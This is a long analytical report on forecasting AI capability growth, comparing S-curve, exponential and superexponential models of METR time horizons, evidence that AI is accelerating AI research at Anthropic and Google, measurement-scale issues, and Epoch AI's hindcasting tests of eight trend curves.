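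The model with separate curves for base ability and reasoning allowed more growth. Its forecast followed METR's original trend until July 2026, when that trend gives a horizon of about eight hours. The reasoning curve was then near its inflection and could at most double the total. If the base curve had almost levelled off by then, the ceiling would be about 16 hours, or 25 if the revised tasks lengthen all horizons as much as they lengthened GPT-5's. The November horizon exceeds both figures. This is weaker evidence than the test of the single curve, because the ceiling is a rough estimate and a large error in the human times for long tasks could explain the difference.

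### Growth that depends on new breakthroughs

The failure of these ceilings doesn't refute the idea of a chain of S-curves. Ge and colleagues expected a plateau only if no breakthrough on the scale of reasoning arrived, so a defender can say that one arrived. METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI models doing AI research. That could count as a new technology in the chain or just a faster way of improving the old ones. Unless forecasters decide in advance what counts as a breakthrough, the theory can fit any result.

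The S-curve view would be easier to test if researchers measured each component separately. They could run the same AI model with its reasoning switched on and off and compare the two time horizons. If the ratio between them stopped growing from one generation of models to the next while the overall horizon kept rising, something other than reasoning would have to be driving progress.

The slowdown forecast in *METR Time Horizons* is easier to test because it specifies a component, reinforcement learning, and a date, 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

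Time horizons may keep growing even if a component levels off. Ge and colleagues cite work by Sinha and others, who found that diminishing gains in accuracy on single steps can add up to exponential growth in the length of tasks a model completes. Suppose that a task succeeds only if every step does, and that mistakes are independent. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5% the length is 138 steps, and at 99.75% it is 277. The gains in accuracy shrink, but each halving of the error rate doubles the length of the task. Under these assumptions, time horizons would stop growing only if developers could no longer halve the error rate, for instance because some mistakes came from ambiguous instructions that no model could resolve.

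## The view that AI progress is faster than exponential

There are two arguments that AI progress is faster than exponential. The first is based on how progress is measured. If developers could remove an AI model's mistakes altogether, instead of repeatedly halving them, the model could do tasks of any length and its time horizon would be infinite. To get there, the horizon would at some point have to grow faster than any exponential. The second argument is that AI models help to build better AI models, which raises the growth rate of AI.

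Either argument could be right without the other. If each doubling of the horizon took less additional compute than the last, the horizon would grow faster than exponentially even if effective compute grew at a constant rate. It could also do so if AI researchers made effective compute grow faster and faster, even if each doubling took as much additional compute as before.

### Why a time horizon might become infinite

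Kwa and colleagues made the first argument in their original study. METR's 50% horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which an AI succeeds half the time. An AI that succeeded at more than half of the tasks of every length would have no finite 50% horizon. An exponential trend is finite at every date, so if AI ever reaches that level, the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially on the way.

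The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, gives another reason to expect the curve to bend upward well before then. Moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while moving from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes skill at planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. Every long project uses those skills, so an AI that improves at one should improve at others too, and later doublings should be easier.

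A critic of the argument objects that longer tasks give an AI more chances to make a fatal mistake. The horizon is inversely proportional to the chance of such a mistake at each step, so it stays finite unless that chance is zero. If the chance halves at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially forever. If the chance falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero at date T, the horizon at date t is proportional to 1/(T - t), so it grows hyperbolically.

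The forecasters reply that speed can make up for mistakes. An AI that works 100 times faster than a person could attempt a long task 100 times while the person attempts it once. Even if each attempt had only a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. But the AI would have to recognise which attempt had succeeded. That is easy when the task is to write a program that passes a set of tests, and much harder when the task is to design a good experiment.

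An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's set, but could still be bad at learning from a few examples or at creative work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares the horizon to the average time a machine runs between failures, which becomes infinite when the machine's reliability reaches 100%.

The argument also doesn't imply when the curve should bend. One forecaster guessed that the effect would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, measured at 80% success. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, the 40-hour 50% horizon of November 2026 corresponds to only seven to ten hours at 80%. A straight trend up to now would therefore be little evidence against the argument. The forecasters also called the speed-up they had seen by late 2025 weak evidence for the argument.

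### How much easier each doubling gets

The AI Futures Project's model expresses the first argument as a single number, d. If the first doubling of the horizon takes a time T₁, the second takes d·T₁, the third d²·T₁, and so on. (The model measures these steps in effective compute, which is equivalent to time only while effective compute grows at a constant rate.) With d = 1, growth is exponential. With d above 1, each doubling is harder than the last. With d below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time:

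T₁·(1 + d + d² + ...) = T₁/(1 - d)

The resulting curve is a hyperbola with exponent q = ln 2/(-ln d). A value of 0.9 gives a q of 6.6.

The next table starts from a 40-hour horizon and a first doubling of 3.6 months, the pace METR measured in November 2026.

| d | Years until the horizon reaches 20 working years | Years until it becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.8 | never |
| 1 | 3.0 | never |
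| 0.92 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.85 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The published model is just as sensitive to d. With its default settings, changing d from 0.92 to 1 delays superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to match the *AI 2027* scenario, changing d from 0.85 to 1 delays it from December 2027 to November 2034.

In June 2025, a computational physicist published a long critique of the first version, which forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters had given the superexponential curve a weight of about 40 to 45% and fixed d at 0.9, with no range of uncertainty. The critic pointed out that the date of the infinite horizon, T₁/(1 - d), doesn't depend on the current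 horizon. An AI that could do only a nanosecond of work today would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one that could do 15 minutes.

He also fitted two three-parameter superexponential curves to METR's data. They fitted almost equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. When he ran the model backwards, it put the speed of AI research in 2022 at about 0.6 times what it would have been without any AI tools, which makes no sense.

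The forecasters accepted the last point. A bug in the code had made the benefit of AI tools grow too evenly over time, and fixing it delayed the median date by about nine months. With that and other corrections, one forecaster's median for the superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. After the fix, the superexponential curve matched past horizons much better, though the forecasters credited this to luck because they had not tested it before publication.

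The forecasters rejected the nanosecond objection. They argue that doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This answers the objection but leaves the forecast dependent on d. They chose a new central value of 0.92 for d mainly because of their own sense of how hard long projects are, and because a much lower value, such as 0.7, would fit the past badly. They now say they originally gave superexponential growth too little weight. A value of 1 is also consistent with METR's data, so whether the forecast reaches an infinite horizon in four years or never reaches one depends mostly on whether the argument about long projects is right.

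### A hyperbola fitted to METR's data

After METR measured GPT-5 in 2025, one analyst fitted hyperbolas to its time horizons and reported that they matched the data much better than an exponential. With q = 2, the hyperbola's total squared error was 0.209, against 1.29 for the exponential. But he fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then measured both errors in the horizons. The same kind of mismatch favoured the single logistic curve in Ge and colleagues' comparison.

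A second analyst refitted the curves, using the same method for both:

| Curve | Error when fitted to horizons | Error when fitted to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.107 | 1.29 |
| Hyperbola | 0.209 | about 6.9 |

The exponential did better under both methods, and the first analyst agreed that his conclusion had been wrong. His own results contained a hint of this, since the hyperbola's error kept falling as he raised q, up to q = 40. At that value each doubling takes only about 2% less time than the one before, so the curve is nearly an exponential.

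The hyperbolas with low exponents have since failed. They predicted that the horizon would become infinite on 6 November 2025 for q = 1, 6 May 2026 for q = 2 and 15 November 2026 for q = 3, but METR's November update put it at about a work week. A hyperbola with q = 5 doesn't reach infinity until December 2027, so these failures don't rule out every hyperbola. The second analyst also found that a double exponential looked almost identical to the exponential over the period measured, though it predicts much faster growth afterwards.

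### AI that speeds up its own development

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the causal argument with one equation:

dA/dt = k·A^r

A is the capability of AI, and k is a constant. The exponent r describes how much faster AI improves when it is more capable, since doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^r. If r is 1, the percentage growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially. If r is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. With r = 1/2, for example, A grows as the square of time. If r is above 1, A follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite at a finite date.

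There is also a narrow range between exponential and hyperbolic growth:

dA/dt = k·A·log A

Here the percentage growth rate is proportional to log A, so A grows as a double exponential, which never becomes infinite. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

To compare the cases, suppose that A starts at 10 and initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year.

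| Rate of improvement | Years to reach 1,000 | Years to reach 1,000,000 | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| k·A^(1/2) | 26 | 910 | never |
| k·A | 6.6 | 17 | never |
| k·A·log A | 3.6 | 6.0 | never |
| k·A² | 1.43 | 1.44 | after 1.44 years |

The research equation that Whitfill and colleagues used gives one way to estimate r. If AI labour takes the place of experiments in that equation, and that labour equals the available computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, then with a fixed supply of computation:

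r = 1 + λ - β

Growth is then hyperbolic if λ is larger than β, that is, if the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Whitfill and colleagues used a λ/β ratio of 0.95, which would put r just below 1. No estimate of this ratio is precise enough to show whether it is above or below 1.

These equations treat feedback as instantaneous, but developers need time to train a new model and put it to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of one feedback cycle the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some positive minimum, only a finite number of generations can occur before any given date. Each generation makes a finite improvement, so capability stays finite however large the improvements are. Under this limit, even adding A² each generation, which gives a hyperbola in continuous time, produces only double exponential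 growth.

In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. This result requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. Chip factories and training runs take time, so according to the paper, the generation time probably has a minimum. If each generation improves AI by a constant percentage, growth would then speed up while the generation time was falling and become a faster exponential once it stopped falling. In that case, a superexponential curve could fit AI progress well for a few years but give wrong forecasts if extended.

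### The acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence for feedback is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. The infinite-horizon argument can't explain a faster rise in this index, because the index doesn't use task lengths.

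Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the acceleration may not be real.

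The unreleased models matter a great deal because, as Mowshowitz notes, someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress made a single jump with Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in its rate.

A doubling of the rate supports the feedback argument only if AI caused the doubling. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

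Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, saying that its redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore much stronger than the public evidence that AI was the reason.

Anthropic's position was less definite. In August it reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that Anthropic added in the private version of that report that it might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

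### How much faster researchers would have to work

Another way to test the claim is to ask how much AI would have to help each researcher to double the rate of progress, as Cotra (2026) does in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If better algorithms normally contribute half of the growth in effective compute, and training computation keeps growing at its usual pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double that growth. If they normally contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

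Better algorithms in turn need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computation available for experiments stays fixed, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast would then take about six to nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for ideas becoming harder to find as research speeds up, and estimates roughly ten times as much, with wide uncertainty. Each researcher would then get about ten days' work done in a day, which is worth more than hiring nine more people per researcher, because they would have to coordinate with one another.

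Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold from internal models, which fits. But a survey by METR (2026) gives reason for caution about such reports. Participants typically said that AI tools had made them three times faster but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. By Cotra's reasoning, doubling labour would raise overall progress by only 20 to 30%. However, the survey was done in the spring, and its participants may not have had models as capable as Anthropic's internal ones in the autumn.

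Records of code avoid the problem of self-reports but measure something narrower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years up to 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. This evidence makes a substantial effect on research likely but doesn't independently confirm a tenfold gain.

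### New forecasts and a different result at Google

The assessment surprised the AI Futures Project as well. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect that in 2027 there will be an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers.

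To update the model, they kept only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for this AI researcher is February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later, because this implies that AI's contribution was growing more slowly.

This procedure relies on the part of the model that was least likely to be right before the assessment came out. If the model failed to predict the speed-up because its structure is wrong, selecting the simulations that happen to match won't correct that structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler methods give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods extend recent trends without further acceleration, so much of the change in their forecast comes from the faster current rate and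 doesn't require a superexponential curve.

In October 2026, however, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

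If AI labour were already doubling progress wherever developers used it heavily, Google should have seen some of the effect. Its result therefore counts against a large effect across the industry, as does the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR added other developers' models. Google's result is weaker evidence against an effect at Anthropic, because the two companies may use AI differently and their indices may not be comparable. Google's position may also be changing, though the evidence for this is an interview remark rather than a measurement. In late November its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

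One year of doubled progress could be the start of a feedback loop or a one-time step up to a faster exponential. If there is a loop strong enough to produce superexponential growth, the rate at Anthropic should rise again as newer models take over more of the research, and other developers should speed up once their own models are equally useful. If the rate stays near twice its old level through several more generations of models, AI will have sped up progress, but growth will still be exponential.

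## Whether measures of AI capability have a scale that supports growth claims

METR found that Anthropic's models now gain points on a capability index about twice as fast as before. Their abilities are improving twice as fast only if a point near the top of the index represents as much ability as a point lower down. Claims that AI capabilities grow exponentially, or faster or slower than that, depend on a similar assumption about the scale used to measure them.

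### Three kinds of scale

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing positions in a race show that the second runner beat the third, but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, so going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as going from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as one for length, money or time, also has a true zero, so multiples and percentages are meaningful.

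| Scale | What can change without losing information | A claim the scale supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any stretching that keeps the order | this model is better than that one |
| Interval | the zero and the unit | progress was faster this year than last year |
| Ratio | the unit | the quantity grows by 40% a year |

A claim of constant percentage growth requires a ratio scale. On an interval scale, a forecaster can still test whether a trend is straight or curved, because moving the zero or changing the unit doesn't bend a straight line. On an ordinal scale, the shape of a trend has no meaning, because anyone can turn a rising series into a straight line, an exponential or an S-curve by stretching some parts of the axis and squeezing others.

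### The same models on two charts

Epoch AI's chart of its capability index looks like a fairly steady climb, while METR's chart of time horizons in hours curves sharply upward. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the two charts are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes.

The next table shows five invented models released at equal intervals. It uses Epoch AI's rate of about five ECI points per doubling of the horizon and Lewis's finding that completing another 6% of METR's tasks corresponds to about one doubling.

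| Model | ECI | METR tasks completed | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 50% | 15 minutes |
| B | 135 | 56% | 30 minutes |
| C | 140 | 62% | 1 hour |
| D | 145 | 68% | 2 hours |
| E | 150 | 74% | 4 hours |

The ECI and the share of tasks rise in a straight line, while the horizon rises exponentially. Both descriptions are correct because the ECI behaves like the logarithm of the horizon. The choice of axis also doesn't affect the forecast of when AI will be able to do a given task, since a model with an ECI of 155 would have a horizon of eight hours.

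The choice of scale affects how large each advance seems. The step from D to E equals the step from A to B in ECI points but is eight times as large in hours. Among real models, Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, which is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If every five points represent a doubling in hours, the later gap is nearly 30 times the earlier one in hours.

Lewis thinks comparisons of time horizons show that hours can't be a measure of capability. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

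### The case against any scale of general capability

Lewis argues that no existing measure puts AI capability on even an interval scale. A test score has to reflect the skill being tested, and that skill has to reflect what people care about. Even when these links are loose, scores can still be used for ranking. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but the scores don't show that they are 50% better. Sprint times are an exception because running speed is almost exactly what people mean by "fast". Faster footballers tend to be better, but doubling a player's speed wouldn't make him twice as good at football.

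In the ECI, the size of a point depends on the formula that converts scores into capability. Under a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. Another curve would give different distances. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the benchmark scores as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.868 versus 0.864). Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because switching between such curves would barely change the overall trend.

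He is more worried that the benchmarks change along with the models. The ECI allows benchmarks to differ in difficulty and slope but assumes that their curves otherwise have the same shape. If that is wrong, a change in the tests can appear in the fit as a change in the models. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and reasoning models appeared in the same year. The ECI's speed-up in 2024 may therefore come partly from testing models on what they had just become good at.

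METR's tasks may have a similar flaw. Measured progress sped up at about the time models had mastered the single-step tasks, which make up most of the easiest quarter. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady improvement would look faster from then on. In that case, the 2024 speedup in both measures would not independently confirm that AI progress sped up.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because a real acceleration could have produced the same data. It also concerns a single change in 2024, so it doesn't explain the second speed-up, at Anthropic since October 2025, unless the tests changed again.

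His objection to time horizons is different: their exponential growth may reflect how human working time depends on difficulty, while AI ability rises in a straight line. Psychologists have found that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, and that more able people are faster by a roughly constant factor. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers at maintenance tasks from METR's code, but few people would call the engineers ten times as intelligent.

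### Time, price and error rate

The best reply is that forecasters don't need a scale of general capability, because they can use hours, dollars and error rates, which have true zeros whether or not intelligence does. If the horizon on METR's tasks doubles every 3.6 months, that describes growth in how much human work AI can replace on those tasks. Similarly, the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score can fall by a constant percentage a year, and a model can make half as many mistakes as its predecessor. Lewis himself regards economic measures as the least bad summary of AI progress, because what people pay for a better model shows what it is worth to them.

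This reply is enough for many forecasts. We can forecast when AI will complete month-long software tasks from a trend in hours, without defining capability. But that trend applies only to task length. As Lewis notes, horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and early 2026, while the measured effect of AI on software engineers in METR's studies went from a 20% slowdown to a speed-up of, very roughly, 20%.

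Hours and dollars can give different measures of a task's difficulty. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time horizon study, discussed this in a January 2026 METR note on the metric's limits. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with a model's success rate. Kwa would have expected price to be a decent proxy for hours of work, and he doesn't know why it wasn't. Time horizons also differ between fields. They are similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen.

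### A spline from human time to AI difficulty

A time horizon is in real hours, but doubling it need not be equally hard at every length. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen, both statisticians at Berkeley, tested that assumption in October 2026 on METR's 228 revised tasks and 26 AI models. Their simpler version is:

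log(p/(1 - p)) = α - β·f(log₂ t)

Here p is the probability of success, α is the model's ability, t is the human time, and β is a slope that all the models share. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline restricted only in that it can't fall as tasks get longer. If f is a straight line, the formula becomes a version of METR's.

A fuller version allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and accounts for a model's tendency to get the same result each time it attempts a task. A model's attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

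The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The researchers tested the curve on groups of related tasks left out of the fit. Both versions of the curve predicted the results better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from models whose horizons METR had estimated at two to 15 minutes.

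With the spline, the trend in hours has a steep step where models cross the flat stretch. METR's published trend mostly lacks this step because its formula draws a straight line through the flat part. The researchers also plotted the abilities without converting them to hours, and after rescaling, these abilities almost matched the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² of 0.996). METR's chart is therefore a good record of relative ability on its tasks, even where the hours on its axis are wrong.

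The flat stretch is unlikely to have caused the speed-up in 2024, since the estimated abilities follow nearly the same path as METR's trend. Lewis's explanation is still possible, because the spline model also assumes that long and short tasks distinguish between models equally sharply.

The relation between human time and difficulty could change again for tasks longer than 30 hours, where the data end. If difficulty rose more slowly with human time, horizons would grow much faster even though ability grew at its usual rate. The AI Futures Project predicts something like this, arguing that very long projects all need the same planning skills. If difficulty rose more steeply, horizons would stall without any slowdown in ability. A future change in the horizon trend could therefore come from the tasks instead of the models.

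### Uncertain horizons and steadier doubling times

The horizon of any single model is very uncertain. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 had a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR calculated how much the results depend on reasonable choices in the analysis:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizons of recent models |
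|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the curve relating task length to success | up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | usually within 10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Errors in the human times | perhaps 30% lower for the leading models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

In one test, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had improved. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

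The human times are also imprecise. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts were within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. These errors probably exaggerated the lengths of the tasks that seem longest. When he corrected for this and left out the public tasks, he got a horizon of five hours and 20 minutes for Opus 4.6, less than half the published figure.

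Other corrections make horizons longer. METR ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates a task's length, but if someone gives up after eight hours, the task probably takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler found that including these attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

The doubling time changed little in that reanalysis because it depends on ratios over a very wide range. The increase from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.6's 12 hours is more than 14 doublings, so halving the Opus 4.6 figure removes only one.

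The same error matters much more over short periods. GPT-5 had a horizon of about three and a half hours on the revised tasks, and Opus 4.6 came out six months later. The doubling time between them is 3.4 months if Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon, but 7.7 months if it has a six-hour horizon. In Kwa's note for METR, his colleague Tom Cunningham warns that most of the longer tasks lack human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The long-run exponential is therefore much better established than the recent change in its rate.

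### Benchmark tasks and delegated work

None of these checks shows whether the trend holds for ordinary work. There, Naam found 80% horizons 33 times shorter at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google than the benchmark trend implies. He also gives ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the companies' results with his 26.7-hour estimate for the best model available on 1 September. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare the same models.

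The ratio of 133 implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI's own claims sound far more impressive. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Naam's source is a second OpenAI report, published in November and subtitled *The jagged frontier*. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents now complete 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours.

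These figures are compatible. A 46% success rate on tasks of that length suggests a 50% horizon of slightly more than two hours. That is roughly ten times the 80% horizon, whereas the ratio on METR's tasks is four to six. The agents' success rate at OpenAI therefore falls slowly as tasks get longer, and they fail at many short tasks too. At 50% success, the benchmark and workplace horizons would differ by a factor of roughly 10 to 25, which is smaller than Naam's figure but still large.

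Naam also addresses the objection that some delegated tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the tasks at every length had no solution, even a perfect AI could complete at most 80% of them. Kwa similarly argues that if 2% of a benchmark's tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would fall to zero.

Other features of the data make OpenAI's agents look better than they would under METR's rules. The models METR tests have to finish without help, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention over the six months before September. The Rundown AI also reports that OpenAI's success charts from September left out uncertain outcomes.

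Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that people remain involved in the company's AI research. This fits the same general picture, but it doesn't confirm the ratio of 41 because it concerns the research process as a whole, not the length of tasks.

Forecasts depend on whether the gap is a constant factor or is growing. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every 3.6 months, workplace horizons would trail the benchmark trend by about 18 months. If workplace horizons grow more slowly than benchmark horizons, the delay keeps getting longer.

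Naam's evidence for slower growth covers only four months at OpenAI. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months should grow only 2.2-fold in that time, which is a small increase to detect in noisy data. OpenAI's September report also describes researchers giving agents increasingly complex work. If, as the models improved, the researchers chose harder tasks of the same length, the measured horizon would rise more slowly than on a fixed set of tasks.

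There is also good reason to expect a real difference, because training on tasks a computer can score could make benchmark horizons grow faster than horizons on work that is hard to score. The evidence for a large gap is therefore fairly strong, but there is only weak evidence that the gap is growing. OpenAI could settle whether it is growing by giving the same sample of past requests to each new model.

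The two possibilities soon lead to different forecasts. Starting from 12 minutes in September 2026, an 80% horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would reach an eight-hour working day in about April 2028. If it doubles every 207 days, as in METR's original trend, it would get there in about September 2029.

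## Which curve best predicts AI results it was not fitted to

The two forecast dates are a year and a half apart only because they assume different growth rates. Forecasters using either rate can show a curve that closely fits the results of past AI models, so fit alone doesn't settle which rate to use. A better test is hindcasting, which fits each curve to earlier models and scores it only on later ones.

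### Why a close fit is weak evidence

A straight line has two adjustable constants and a quadratic has three, so the quadratic never fits the data worse than the line. It passes exactly through any three points with different dates, even random ones. In AI data, some of the bend it captures may be real, but some will come from accidents such as which tasks METR happened to include, and extending the curve carries both into the forecast.

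Only record-setting models show how fast the frontier is moving, and there have been too few of them to average out most of these accidents. In September 2026, Epoch AI based the trend lines for its capabilities index on 13 reasoning models and 10 models without reasoning. Each model's score can also depend on a handful of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon significantly. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity and machine-learning problems, which developers were already training their models to solve.

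Successive records are not independent. Each record is by definition higher than the last, so almost any rising curve will seem to fit a list of them. The models are also scored on the same tests, and many come from a few developers who reuse data and training methods. If the tests happen to favour one method, every model trained with it will score too high, and the resulting run of errors in the same direction can look like a change in the trend.

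### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested how well eight curves predicted later results on four measures of capability. The first measure was its own index, the ECI, which it extended back to March 2022 by adding a score for GPT-3.5. The second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on the revised tasks. Epoch AI built the other two using item response theory. One is a mathematics index that combines several sets of problems, from school competitions to FrontierMath, and the other is an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

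In the table, y is the measure of capability and t is time in years. The last column gives the meaning of each curve when y is the logarithm of the time horizon.

| Curve | Formula | Growth of the horizon in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + b·t | exponential |
| Two lines | separate a and b for reasoning and non-reasoning models | exponential, with a jump and a new rate |
| Line with an optional break | one line, or two that meet at a date chosen from the data | exponential, with at most one change of rate |
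| Log-augmented line | y = a + t·(b + c·ln t) | slightly faster than exponential |
| Quadratic | y = a + b·t + c·t² | faster than exponential |
| Power law | y = a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | faster than exponential |
| Exponential | y = a + b·exp(c·t) | double exponential |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ - t) | infinite at date t₀ |

In this study, "acceleration" means growth faster than a single exponential, because a straight line on the logarithm of the horizon, or roughly on the ECI, already means exponential growth in hours.

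None of the eight curves levels off, so the study compares steady growth with faster growth and doesn't test S-curves. It doesn't test Wright's law either, because all eight curves are functions of time rather than effort.

Epoch AI tested the curves with an expanding window. For METR's horizons, it first fitted every curve to models released up to January 2024 and compared the predictions with the results of all later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the comparison, continuing until the data ran out. The first cutoff was June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

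Epoch AI calculated the typical error for the next model alone and for all models within three, six, nine and 12 months. It chose six months as the main forecast period before seeing the results, so it could not pick a period that favoured a particular curve. A longer period would have been a harder test, but the record is too short for many examples.

It also prepared four versions of each dataset. One contained only record-setting models, and another contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave a value for every day, so that a period with many releases would not count more than a quiet one. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

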